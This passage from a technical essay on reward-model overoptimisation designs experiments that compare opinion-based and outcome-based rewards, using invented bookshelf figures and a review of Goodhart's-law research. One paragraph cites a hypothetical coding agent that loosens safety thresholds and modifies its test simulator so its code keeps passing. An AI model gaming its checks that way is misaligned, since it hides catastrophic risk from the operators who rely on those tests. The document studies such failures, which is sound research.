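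The experimenter trains a separate reward model on each set of labels, using the same size, starting weights and training settings, and trains a third, the matched-accuracy control, on improved appearance labels. The experimenter then optimises the same policy against each reward model and measures true utility by the engineer's full inspection, which neither set of labels copies.

The reward in the consequence arm is still a prediction, because the reward model's only input is the instructions. This arm tests whether a reward model is harder to exploit when it is trained on outcomes. Testing a reward that measures the outcome of each new output would require a separate arm.

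The invented numbers below show how the fitted curves could look under best-of-n, with true utility in standard deviations.

| Labels | α | β | KL at peak | Draws at peak | Peak true utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Appearance | 0.8 | 0.20 | 4.0 | 150 | 0.80 |
| Improved appearance | 1.0 | 0.20 | 6.3 | 1,400 | 1.25 |
| Consequence | 1.0 | 0.16 | 9.8 | 47,000 | 1.56 |

Peak true utility is 0.31 higher with the consequence labels than with the improved appearance labels, and this difference is the estimated effect of grounding the labels. In this example, it comes entirely from a lower β, so the early gains are the same but true utility stays higher as the policy moves further from its starting point.

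The improved appearance labels have the same β as the ordinary ones, but their peak comes later because their α is higher. A later peak is therefore not enough to show that a reward holds up better as distance grows. The experimenter should report both α and β, and train several reward models in each arm with different random seeds to see how much these values vary by chance. If the experiment stopped at 1,000 draws, the consequence arm would still be rising, and the experimenter would have to guess where it peaks.

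### Why more or better labels also move the peak

The two arms can have the same number of labels but different amounts of information. Suppose a quarter of the appearance labels are wrong at random and the consequence labels are all right. Errors at this rate halve the average difference between the better and worse output in the labels, and estimating a difference half as large with the same relative precision takes about four times as many labels. The 20,000 appearance labels would then be worth about 5,000 accurate ones. In that case, Gao and colleagues' results and Aouad and colleagues' law both imply a lower peak for the appearance arm, even if grounding has no effect of its own.

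New labels can have a similar effect. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a policy in four rounds. Before each round, they collected gold labels on the latest policy's outputs and trained a new proxy. Overoptimisation generally shrank from round to round, though some remained after the fourth. Keeping all the earlier labels worked best, but it also meant the last proxy was trained on four times as much data as the first. If the consequence arm keeps receiving results from newly built shelves while the appearance arm uses a fixed set of ratings, the benefits of newer and more plentiful data will look like benefits of grounding.

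The experimenter can separate these explanations by repeating both arms with different numbers of labels, such as 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000, and plotting peak height against the number of labels. If consequence labels are merely less noisy, the appearance arm should reach the same peaks with more labels. If raters consistently prefer instructions that look thorough but produce weak shelves, extra ratings will teach the reward model that preference more precisely, and the appearance arm's peak will level off below the consequence arm's.

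## Results that would show removal, delay or relocation

If the load-test arm of the bookshelf experiment still beats the improved-rating arm after the experimenter has matched their accuracy and varied the number of labels, grounding might have removed the Goodhart effect, delayed it or moved it. If grounding removed the effect, a developer could optimise against load tests indefinitely. If it only delayed the effect, the developer would still need a rule for when to stop. If it moved the effect, the problem would appear in something the load test doesn't measure, such as whether the shelf tips over. These results can look identical partway through an experiment, so the experimenter needs to decide in advance which curves would count as which result.

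### The curves that each result predicts

The table shows how the outcome arm would behave as optimisation pressure increases, assuming that true utility in the matched-accuracy control (the improved-rating arm) rises and then falls.

| Result | True utility in the outcome arm | Proxy reward in the outcome arm | Proxy-true gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removal | Never falls over the tested range | Rises or levels off | Doesn't grow |
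| Delay | Rises and falls like the control's, but peaks at higher pressure | Keeps rising | Grows more slowly |
| Relocation | The rewarded part holds up, but another outcome, a later period or the measurement itself gets worse | Keeps rising | Small for the rewarded part, growing for the whole |
| Merely a better proxy | Higher than with the ordinary rating, but no higher than the control's | Keeps rising | Same as the control's |
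| No effect | Same as with the ordinary rating | Keeps rising | Same as with the ordinary rating |
| Reversal | Lower than the control's | Keeps rising | Usually grows faster than the control's |

Removal is a strict standard because true utility must not fall and the gap between reward and true utility must stay flat. A noisy outcome reward could meet the first condition and still have a growing gap, because strong selection for high reward also favours results that were measured too high by chance. The experimenter should report that as a partial removal. A developer might not mind much, because further optimisation would still do some good.

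Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical case that illustrates relocation. A power company rewards a coding agent for reducing power cuts and for passing periodic simulation tests. Most of the power cuts are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It also modifies the simulator so that its code keeps passing the tests. Power cuts do become rarer, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises and the tests no longer reveal it.

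One experiment can produce different results on different tasks. When Zhao and colleagues gave coding agents richer public tests, the gap between public and private pass rates shrank on one task, barely changed on several and widened on the compiler, where the extra tests' requirements conflicted in tightly connected code. An average over the tasks would have hidden these differences. They conclude that richer tests help an agent that has the ability but lacks the signal, and can backfire when the task is too hard. The changes look like an improvement, no effect and a reversal, but the gap alone can't confirm that, because it can widen when the public pass rate rises as well as when the private one falls.

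### Four quantities to estimate

Peak position is the pressure at which true utility is highest. It measures delay directly, but it is hard to estimate because the curve is nearly flat around the peak. In best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.2, true utility peaks at about 1,400 draws but stays within 0.02 standard deviations of its maximum from about 320 to about 7,600 draws. A small measurement error could put the estimated peak anywhere in that range.

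True utility at the highest pressure is a simpler measure, because the experimenter can compare the arms at the end of the range without fitting a curve. But the result depends heavily on where the range ends, and a high value doesn't show whether the curve is still rising. In the invented results for the four arms, the load test ended at 63% sound shelves, which was the best of the three proxies but already below its peak of 66%.

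The slope of the gap is the rate at which proxy reward diverges from true utility, for example per nat of KL. It can give an early warning because the gap often grows before true utility falls. But a larger gap doesn't always mean a worse policy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, reinforcement learning at first had a larger gap than best-of-n but later reached a higher peak gold reward. Adding a KL penalty also widened the gap, by raising the proxy reward at a given KL without measurably changing the gold reward. Experimenters should therefore always report the gap alongside true utility.

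The interaction of arm with pressure measures how the difference between two arms changes as pressure rises. All the arms start from the same policy, so the difference is zero at first. If both arms follow the best-of-n curve, the advantage of the outcome arm (B) over the control (C) is

(α_B − α_C) · d − (β_B − β_C) · d²,

where d is again the square root of the KL divergence. Matching the accuracy of the two rewards should make their α values similar, so the claim about grounding is mostly a claim about β, which sets how quickly the gains shrink with distance.

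### How delay can look like removal

Suppose true utility in both arms of a best-of-n experiment follows d(α − βd), the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted, with α = 1. The rating arm has β = 0.2 and peaks at 6.25 nats, while the outcome arm has β = 0.1 and peaks at 25 nats. Grounding therefore delays the fall but does not remove it. The table gives true utility in standard deviations.

| Draws | KL (nats) | Rating arm | Outcome arm | Difference |
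| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 | 1.04 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 | 1.54 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.25 | 1.84 | 0.59 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 | 2.16 | 1.00 |
| 200 billion | 25.0 | 0.00 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

An experimenter who stops at 1,000 draws per prompt sees neither arm fall and might conclude that both rewards are safe. One who continues to 60,000 draws sees the rating arm fall while the outcome arm keeps rising, which looks like removal of the Goodhart effect. Finding the outcome arm's peak would take 200 billion draws per prompt, which is too many for any best-of-n experiment.

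Statisticians call a value like this censored. When a medical trial ends while some patients are still alive, for example, the researchers know only that those patients survived past its end. Here the experimenter knows only that the outcome arm peaks above 10 nats, at least 1.6 times as far from the starting policy as the rating arm does.

The short experiment still gives evidence about whether grounding helps, because the difference between the arms grows by 0.1 standard deviations per nat throughout and reaches 0.59 by 1,000 draws. But it can't show whether grounding removes the Goodhart effect or only delays it.

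Fitting a curve and extending it doesn't settle this either. Consider the formula

3.6 · (1 − e^(−d/3.4)).

An alternative curve stays within 0.02 standard deviations of the outcome arm's curve up to 60,000 draws. Beyond that, it levels off at 3.6, whereas the outcome arm's true curve reaches 2.5 and then declines. With realistic amounts of noise, the same data would fit both curves, so the prediction of a later peak would come from the experimenter's choice of formula. Real curves also may not be smooth. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) points to earlier experiments in which true reward rose with the proxy and then suddenly collapsed, a drop that the earlier part of the curve would not have predicted.

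Even the rating arm's fall is easy to miss, because at 60,000 draws it is only 0.09 standard deviations below its peak. If the difference between the outputs chosen at the peak and at 60,000 draws has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, the experimenter needs about 800 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting the fall with a one-sided test at the 5% level.

### Rules to set before the experiment

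The experimenter should fix the range of pressure, or a rule for choosing it, before seeing any results, so that they aren't tempted to stop where the outcome arm looks best. A reasonable rule would be to keep multiplying n by four until the control has clearly fallen, then test every arm at two more levels.

The KL range determines how long a delay the experiment can rule out. In the example, ruling out a peak at twice the rating arm's KL would take about 730,000 draws per prompt. Reinforcement learning can reach a higher KL with less compute. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so training for twice as long would reach about four times the KL. However, the reinforcement learning curve has a different shape from the best-of-n curve.

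An easier check is to weaken the outcome arm until it fails within the range. If the arm uses a reward model trained on outcome labels, this means using fewer labels. Under the scaling law that Farias and his co-authors propose, the useful KL for a reward model grows with the logarithm of its training data, so ten times as many comparisons should add about 2.3 nats. Suppose reward models trained on 2,000, 6,000 and 20,000 outcome labels peak at steadily higher KL, and the one trained on 60,000 shows no peak. Its peak probably lies just beyond the range. If the weakened versions level off and never fall, removal becomes more plausible.

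An equivalence margin is the smallest difference that the experimenter would care about. Experimenters need one because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there isn't one. A common rule treats two arms as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lies entirely within the margin. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) set a margin of 1.5 percentage points before comparing two test suites as rewards, then reported with 95% confidence that the stronger suite's advantage was at most 0.75 points.

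A narrow confidence interval requires enough independent training runs that differ only in their random choices. Thousands of test prompts can't replace extra runs, because all the answers from one run come from the same trained policy. Suppose the share of sound shelves varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points. With five runs per arm, the 90% confidence interval for the difference between arms extends 4.7 points either side of the estimate, so the result would show equivalence within a 5-point margin only if the two averages were almost equal. With 20 runs per arm, the interval extends 2.1 points either side.

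To detect relocation, the experimenter has to measure a set of outcomes that no arm rewards. The figures below are invented and show percentages of shelves from the load-test arm.

| Measurement | No optimisation | Moderate | Heavy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passes the load test (rewarded) | 60 | 85 | 94 |
| Passes when someone else repeats the test away from a wall | 60 | 83 | 71 |
| Still holds 20 kilograms after a year | 52 | 70 | 55 |
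| Stays upright when a child-sized dummy climbs it | 70 | 71 | 48 |

The load test alone suggests steady progress. But under heavy optimisation, passing the repeated test has become a worse guide to strength, and the shelves tip over more often in the dummy test. The test after a year shows that much of the moderate arm's gain in lasting strength has gone. These results would count as relocation only if the control arm did better on the same measures, because hard optimisation might cause the same damage under any reward.

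Measuring many outcomes makes false alarms likely. With 20 independent measurements, each tested at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one appears to get worse when nothing has changed. The experimenter should therefore name a few main outcomes in advance, correct for the number of tests, and decide how much each outcome counts towards true utility. Even if no measurement gets worse, the Goodhart effect may have moved to an outcome that wasn't measured. Marklund and colleagues point out that a designer can usually patch any one failure after finding it, but that there are too many possible failures to list beforehand.

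Longer follow-up means both training for longer and watching the results for longer. Zhang planned to continue training to twice the original number of steps, which tests whether a flat curve stays flat. To catch the shelf that fails after a year, the engineer has to keep the policy fixed and go back to inspect what it produced.

### Results that would refute the claim

The claim is that grounding the reward in real outcomes keeps true utility higher under pressure than an equally accurate opinion-based reward would. An experiment refutes this for the task tested if true utility has clearly fallen in the control arm and the outcome arm's advantage at the highest pressure is reliably smaller than the margin. It also refutes the claim if the outcome arm does worse than the control, or if outcome rewards help only because they are more accurate. In that last case, collecting outcomes might still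 be the cheapest way for a developer to get an accurate reward.

With a margin of 5 percentage points, a confidence interval from −1 to 3 for the outcome arm's advantage would refute the claim, and one from 6 to 14 would support it. An interval from −4 to 12 would leave the question open, regardless of the number of runs. If the control arm's performance never falls, any of these intervals would provide little evidence about Goodhart's law.

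Delay supports the claim that outcome rewards resist Goodhart's law better, but counts against the stronger claim that they avoid it. Relocation is harder to classify. If the outcome arm still leads by more than the margin when the experimenter totals the whole panel using the agreed weights, rewarding outcomes has helped despite the new problem. If the lead disappears, the load test only appeared to help because it was also used to evaluate the result.

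### What determines the shape of the curve

For best-of-n, Khalaf and colleagues offer some theoretical guidance about what happens beyond the tested range. When n is very large, best-of-n selects almost entirely from the starting policy's outputs with the highest proxy reward. More draws eventually help if true reward still rises with proxy reward among those outputs, and eventually hurt if it falls. The result assumes that true reward is bounded and that no two outputs tie on proxy reward, so it doesn't apply directly to a pass-or-fail load test.

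The start of the best-of-n curve depends on how well the proxy agrees with true reward across the whole range of outputs, while the end depends on the very top of the proxy ranking. Best-of-n starts from a single random draw, and going from one draw to two changes expected true reward by twice the covariance between true reward and proxy rank, where rank runs from 0 to 1. Because that covariance depends on all outputs, the link that Khalaf and colleagues also draw between the start of the curve and the bottom of the ranking doesn't hold in general.

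A matched-accuracy control can start level with the outcome arm and finish far from it. For example, a reward that ranks outputs correctly except for the top 5%, which it puts in reverse order, still orders 99.75% of pairs correctly. But selecting hard enough on that reward must eventually lower true reward.

Using 60,000 responses to one prompt, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy equal to the true reward except among the highest-scoring responses, where they reversed the relation. As best-of-n drew more responses, true reward rose and then fell. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5%, a gentler selection rule beat best-of-n by about 10% from roughly 50 draws onward. With that many draws, best-of-n picks from the top 5% more than nine times out of ten. To remove the fall, grounding would have to correct the ranking among these top responses, which an ordinary accuracy test hardly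 samples.

### Why no simplified reward is completely safe

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward hackable if some change of policy raises its expected value and lowers the expected value of the true reward. The proxy is unhackable if no such change exists.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room, and the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this proxy is unhackable, because no choice of rooms with a higher proxy reward has a lower true reward. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic earns a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than cleaning the other two rooms.

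The safe version is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose the robot always cleans the attic and the kitchen, which gives a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 2. If it stops cleaning the kitchen and instead cleans the bedroom half the time, the proxy reward rises to 1.5 but the true reward falls to 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Their result covers environments with finitely many states and actions, where reward depends only on the current state and action. Over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or if one of them gives all policies the same expected reward. If neither is true, some small change in how often the policy takes each action in each state raises one expected reward and lowers the other, because expected reward is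 a weighted sum of these frequencies. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a blog post by one of the authors, adds that the result also holds for policies sufficiently close to a given starting policy. Keeping a policy within a KL limit therefore doesn't make a simplified reward unhackable.

The load test doesn't check for sharp edges, so some policy must score better on it while being worse for buyers. The same is true of any outcome reward that omits something people care about. No experiment could show that such a reward has removed every opportunity for a Goodhart effect, because an experiment compares only a finite number of checkpoints. Even if true utility never fell between those checkpoints, that result wouldn't extend to untested policies.

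The theorem doesn't imply that training will find the bad policies. Skalse and colleagues stress that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition of hackability also includes harmless cases, such as an excellent but complicated policy that has a low proxy reward and that training would never reach. The theorem applies equally to ratings and load tests, so we can't use it to determine which would fail first.

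### Catastrophe as capability grows

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues calculate how much information about people's preferences a reward must contain if an extremely capable agent is to maximise it safely:

information ≥ (1/p) · [v ln(v/u) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − u))].

Here v is the true reward below which performance counts as catastrophic. u is the average true reward from maximising a goal unrelated to people's preferences, plus half of that reward's standard deviation. p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face.

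If v = 0.5, u = 0.01 and p is one in a million, the bracket comes to 1.6 nats, or 2.3 bits, so the reward needs at least 2.3 million bits. One comparison between two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so the designer needs at least 2.3 million comparisons. Marklund and colleagues expect realistic cases to require far more information. For a coding agent that runs a company's software, they suggest that specifying one acceptable outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes because most would turn out to be unattainable.

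The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The designer fixes the reward before the agent learns about its environment.
- The agent knows the environment and finds the policy that maximises the reward.
- The true reward of one outcome carries no information about the true reward of any other.
- What people want is unrelated to what the agent can achieve.

The least realistic assumption is that outcomes carry no information about each other, since someone who dislikes one wobbly shelf will probably dislike the next. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups whose members all have the same true reward. The formula stays the same, except that p becomes the chance of reaching a particular group. Marklund and colleagues argue that p would still be tiny, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

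This argument seems less convincing for narrow tasks. If buyers care only whether a shelf is sturdy and safe, a capable agent can nearly always build one that is, so p is close to 1 and the minimum falls from 2.3 million bits to about 2.3. The theorem is much more worrying for an agent that can affect many parts of the world, where people's preferences divide outcomes into a huge number of groups.

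If the assumptions hold, no fixed outcome reward of a practical size can remove Goodhart effects at every level of capability, and grounding could at best delay them. A third theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' law, is consistent with this. Under a mild condition, however little information the designer can supply, optimising some reward with some limited amount of pressure beats the best policy chosen without any information. The theorem proves only that such a combination exists, not what level of pressure is best or whether that level would be higher with a load test than with a rating.

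A flat curve in an experiment wouldn't contradict the theorem, because the agent might not be capable enough yet. Reports should therefore state the range of capability tested, but the theorem is a poor reason to dismiss a removal result within that range. The theorem also doesn't cover rewards that change during use. Silver and Sutton's proposal relies on user feedback to keep correcting the reward, and Marklund and colleagues leave open whether continual updating can prevent catastrophe.

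The theorem applies to the outcome arm but not to the rating arm, where someone judges the agent's action by rating the instructions before anyone builds the shelf. With a sufficiently capable agent, the outcome arm could therefore end up below the rating arm, which would be a reversal. Today's experiments are probably far from that level of capability, but an advantage for the outcome arm at moderate capability may not last.

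The same researchers later proposed a way to express how bad a fall is. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, use two reference values. The baseline value is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent. The orthogonal value is what they would get if events had nothing to do with their preferences, like a city in the game Minecraft replaced by randomly chosen blocks. The degree of catastrophe is

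(baseline value − true utility) / (baseline value − orthogonal value).

A degree of 1 means that the agent has undone everything that made the baseline better than the orthogonal value. Suppose half of all bookshelves are sound without the system (the baseline), and none would be if the instructions were random (the orthogonal value). In the invented results for the four arms, heavy optimisation against the ordinary rating produced 44% sound shelves, a degree of 0.12. The load-test arm's decline was also a Goodhart effect, but 63% of its shelves were sound, so buyers were still better off than without the system.

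## Separating noise effects from out-of-range effects

True utility can fall behind the proxy reward because the proxy is noisy (the regressional effect) or because optimisation has pushed the policy into a region where the proxy no longer tracks the goal (the extremal effect). A developer needs to know which effect is responsible because the remedies differ. For example, testing each bookshelf several times reduces noise, but it doesn't help if the test is a poor measure of unusual shelves.

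### Noise that slows gains without reversing them

Suppose the proxy reward U equals true utility V plus an independent error X, and both V and X are normally distributed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the expected true utility of an output with proxy score u:

E[V | U = u] = E[V] + (u − E[V] − E[X]) · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

The fraction at the end is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from true utility. If true utility and the error both average zero and have equal variances, the fraction is 1/2, so a proxy score of 3 predicts a true utility of 1.5. Averaging four tests of each shelf cuts the error variance to a quarter and raises the fraction to 0.8. A score of 3 then predicts a true utility of 2.4.

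The fraction is always positive, so a higher proxy score always predicts higher true utility. Normal noise reduces the gain from selection, but it never makes further selection harmful.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a partial remedy in which each score is pulled towards the typical value, with noisier scores pulled further. If every score is equally noisy, this leaves the ranking unchanged, so the developer picks the same output. It can help when the noise varies. Suppose one set of instructions scores 3 on a single test and another averages 2.5 over four tests. The formula predicts true utilities of 1.5 and 2.0, so the second set is the better choice.

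### When rare errors are very large

This result depends on large errors being extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, where the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential curve. When errors are normally distributed, an output with a very high score usually has both fairly high true utility and a fairly large error. When errors are heavy-tailed, the high score most likely comes from an enormous error on an output with ordinary true utility.

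Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, selecting for ever higher proxy scores eventually gives the same average true utility as no selection. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. If the error's tail is lighter than exponential and true utility has no upper limit, the same selection raises true utility indefinitely.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows how true utility can rise and then fall. In its example, true utility is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law. The table applies this example to an error that exceeds e with probability (0.01/e)^2.5, for any e above 0.01. The proxy's initial correlation with true utility is 0.999.

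| Outputs kept, by proxy score | Average true utility |
| --- | --- |
| All | 0.50 |
| Top 1 in 10 | 0.95 |
| Top 1 in 70 | 0.99 |
| Top 1 in 4,900 | 0.88 |
| Top 1 in 230,000 | 0.64 |
| Top 1 in 36 million | 0.52 |

With exponential errors, true utility levels off instead of falling.

Independent noise cannot push average true utility below its starting level, however heavy the noise's tail, because a better output always needs less favorable noise to reach a given score. If average true utility does fall below that level, independent noise cannot be the whole cause. This happened in the invented results for the four arms, where the share of sound shelves under the ordinary rating fell from 50% to 44%.

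Heavy-tailed errors also make KL divergence a poor safeguard. Suppose one output in 100 million has a proxy reward error of 10,000. Raising the share of such outputs to one in 1,000 adds about 10 to the average proxy reward, but the KL divergence from the original policy is only about 0.01 nats, and true utility hardly changes.

Real reward models may not have this problem. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts from a chat model with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and found that the scores were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The highest-scoring one was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and add less than 0.03 to the average reward.

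If the errors are light-tailed, independent noise cannot explain why gold reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiment. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors there depended on true utility, so that the outputs with the most inflated proxy reward were also bad. They also say that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open models they tested.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, dropped the assumption that the goal and the error are independent. If the two are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, selecting scores above a high threshold m gives an average goal value of about m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c). Dependence here changes the slope but doesn't produce a rise followed by a fall. The result is much worse when the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be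 largest where the goal is lowest. In one such case, where the goal cannot go below 0 and initially averages 1, selecting for ever higher scores drives that average towards 0.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true utility, yet selection lowers true utility without limit because the worst outputs have the heaviest-tailed errors. Matching two rewards on average accuracy would not reveal this difference in tails.

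### A reward that fails outside its usual range

An extremal effect can occur without noise. Let x be the level of detail in the bookshelf instructions, on a scale where most ordinary instructions fall between 0 and 2. Raters like detail, so the proxy reward is x. True utility is x − 0.1x², because more detail helps at first but eventually makes the important steps hard to find.

| Detail (proxy reward) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
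| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True utility | 0 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0 |

Between 0 and 2, the two scores are close and always rank instructions in the same order. True utility peaks at 5 and returns to zero at 10. Raters who have seen only ordinary instructions have no reason to doubt that more detail is better, and adding more such raters would only reinforce the mistake.

Demski and Garrabrant compare this to the difference between estimating a value between known points and extending a trend beyond them. They warn that problems with the proxy may not appear under weak optimisation. One precaution they discuss is quantilisation, choosing at random from the top fraction f of a trusted set of outputs. If the average error across the trusted set is at most c, the expected overestimate for the chosen output is at most c/f. With c = 0.02, this limit is 0.2 for the top 10%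 and 2 for the top 1%.

### Crossing repeated measurements with wider data

An experimenter can separate the two effects by crossing two treatments. One changes how many times people measure each output, and the other changes whether the reward model's training data include the extreme region. Extreme examples can come from a heavily optimised policy.

The next table shows this calculation for the detail example. The starting policy's level of detail, x, is normally distributed with a mean and standard deviation of 1, which gives an average true utility of 0.8. A reward model trained on ordinary data predicts x, while one trained on wide data predicts x − 0.1x². Each output's score also contains a fixed random error with a variance of 1. Averaging four readings reduces this variance to 0.25. The optimiser is the flexible one from Wahi's example, which stands in for reinforcement learning.

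| Training data | Readings per output | True utility at 4 nats | At 16 nats | At 36 nats | Peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 1 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 16 nats |
| Ordinary | 4 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 10 nats |
| Wide | 1 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.2 | None |
| Wide | 4 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.4 | None |

Extra readings make the early gains steeper with either kind of data. But with ordinary data, the peak also comes at 10 nats instead of 16, and the later fall is much deeper, because less of the optimisation goes into selecting lucky errors and the policy reaches excessive detail sooner. Wide data remove the fall at either noise level. The early gains are smaller, because with wide data the reward rises less steeply with detail, so the same random error matters more.

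The direction in which extra readings move the peak helps to identify the cause:

| Cause | Effect of more readings | Effect of wider data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal noise | Steeper gains, still no peak | None |
| Heavy-tailed noise | Later peak | None |
| Out-of-range failure | Steeper early gains, earlier peak | Later peak or none |

Averaging is a poor way to combine heavy-tailed readings. With the power-law error above, averaging four readings makes a given large error only about eight times rarer. The median of five readings is better because it is badly wrong only if at least three of those readings are.

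The gains with ordinary data follow the curve d(α − βd) exactly. Extra readings raise both α, from 0.8 to 1.0, and β, from 0.10 to 0.16. So a change in β doesn't prove an extremal effect, even though Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to such effects.

Plotting the errors cannot replace the crossed experiment. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation system whose designers had underestimated how much past content shapes a user's preferences. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the measure correlated at 0.8 with the goal, but the setting with the best measured score achieved only 986 on the goal, when 56,539 was possible. The errors look heavy-tailed on a plot, but each setting always produces the same result, so repeating the measurements would give the same errors.

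Farias and his co-authors ran the closest existing experiment, varying both the label noise and the number of comparisons. Their noisy labels differed from the clean ones in 33.6% of cases. Peak gold reward still grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which fits their theory that noise changes the size of the gain but not its general pattern. However, all the responses came from the same starting policy, so the extra data covered new prompts but not more extreme outputs.

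Retraining the reward model in rounds, as Wolf and colleagues did, also widens the data. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing reinforcement learning into k rounds would add βd ln k to the final gold reward and leave the α term unchanged. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round add up to d.

### Falls in simulated worlds without noise

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for falls in true reward in small simulated worlds where the true and proxy rewards can both be calculated exactly. These included grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, grids with a cliff that the agent could slip off, branching trees, and worlds with random transitions between up to 512 states. In each run, they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward and blended the two in different proportions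 to make ten proxies. They raised the optimisation pressure by making the policy less random.

True reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of the experiments, which produced 30,400 data points. That percentage depends on how the researchers sampled the rewards, so it is weak evidence of how often real systems fail. It does show that such falls can be common even without measurement error.

They explain this geometrically, representing each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and each reward increases steadily in one direction through it. An optimiser moves in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, then slides along that face. If the proxy's direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, the first stretch raises true reward, but sliding along a face can lower it.

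For example, suppose instructions vary in sturdiness s, from 0 to 1, and decoration c, from 0 to 2. The proxy is s + 0.5c, while true utility is s − 0.5c because decoration distracts the builder. Starting from zero, the steepest path leads to s = 1 and c = 0.5, where true utility is 0.75. Sturdiness is then at its limit, so only more decoration can raise the proxy. When c reaches 2, the proxy has risen from 1.25 to 2, but true utility has fallen to 0. Data on highly decorated shelves would prevent this only if the reward could be changed in response, and here the reward is a fixed formula.

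Karwowski and colleagues' early-stopping rule requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the two rewards. The rule stops training when the proxy gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. In the example, the angle is 53 degrees and the length is 1.12, so the threshold is 0.89. The proxy gains 1.12 per unit of distance on the first stretch and 0.5 on the second, so training stops at the bend, where true utility is highest.

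The rule prevented every fall in true reward in their experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss is this large because the rule stops as soon as any true reward within the angle could start to fall, even if most would keep rising. If the developer underestimates θ, the rule may not prevent a fall.

### Training against the worst plausible reward

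Later work uses correlation rather than an angle. Laidlaw and colleagues' method, ORPO, penalises the policy as its behaviour moves away from the starting policy's. Liu and colleagues instead train the policy to do well under the worst true reward compatible with a given correlation r. In effect, their training objective is the lower bound on true gain described earlier.

The researchers tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose control for patients, a tomato-watering puzzle and a language model. It achieved better worst-case rewards than ORPO and remained competitive on the true reward. The worst-case result is less impressive than it sounds, because the method trains for almost exactly that measure. The researchers also excluded from this measure any runs that entered situations the starting policy never visited, where an extremal effect is most likely. They separately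 reported how often such situations occurred.

A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and commuting time. It gave the best results when the worst case used only those features, but it performed worse when the true reward included features missing from training.

These methods cannot distinguish noise from an out-of-range failure, because both lower r, the correlation between reward and true utility under the starting policy. In the detail example, r is 0.985 for the noiseless reward x, but only 0.71 for a reward equal to true utility plus normal noise of the same variance. Liu and colleagues' objective weights its penalty by √(1 − r²)/r, which is 0.18 for the noiseless reward and 1.0 for the noisy one. The penalty also grows with distance from the starting policy, but at any given distance this weight is more than five times higher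 for the noisy reward, even though only the noiseless reward ever causes true utility to fall.

### What grounding should change

Grounding may make the regressional effect worse, because a single load test can be noisier than a careful rating. Its likely advantage is that a load test still measures strength when the instructions are unlike anything the rater has seen.

The following table applies this to the detail example. The rating has an error variance of 1 and always rises with more detail. The load test has an error variance of 3 but is assumed to follow true utility over the whole range. Averaging the results of 12 builders reduces the load test's error variance to 0.25.

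| KL (nats) | Rating | Load test, one builder | Load test, 12 builders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 36 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 64 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

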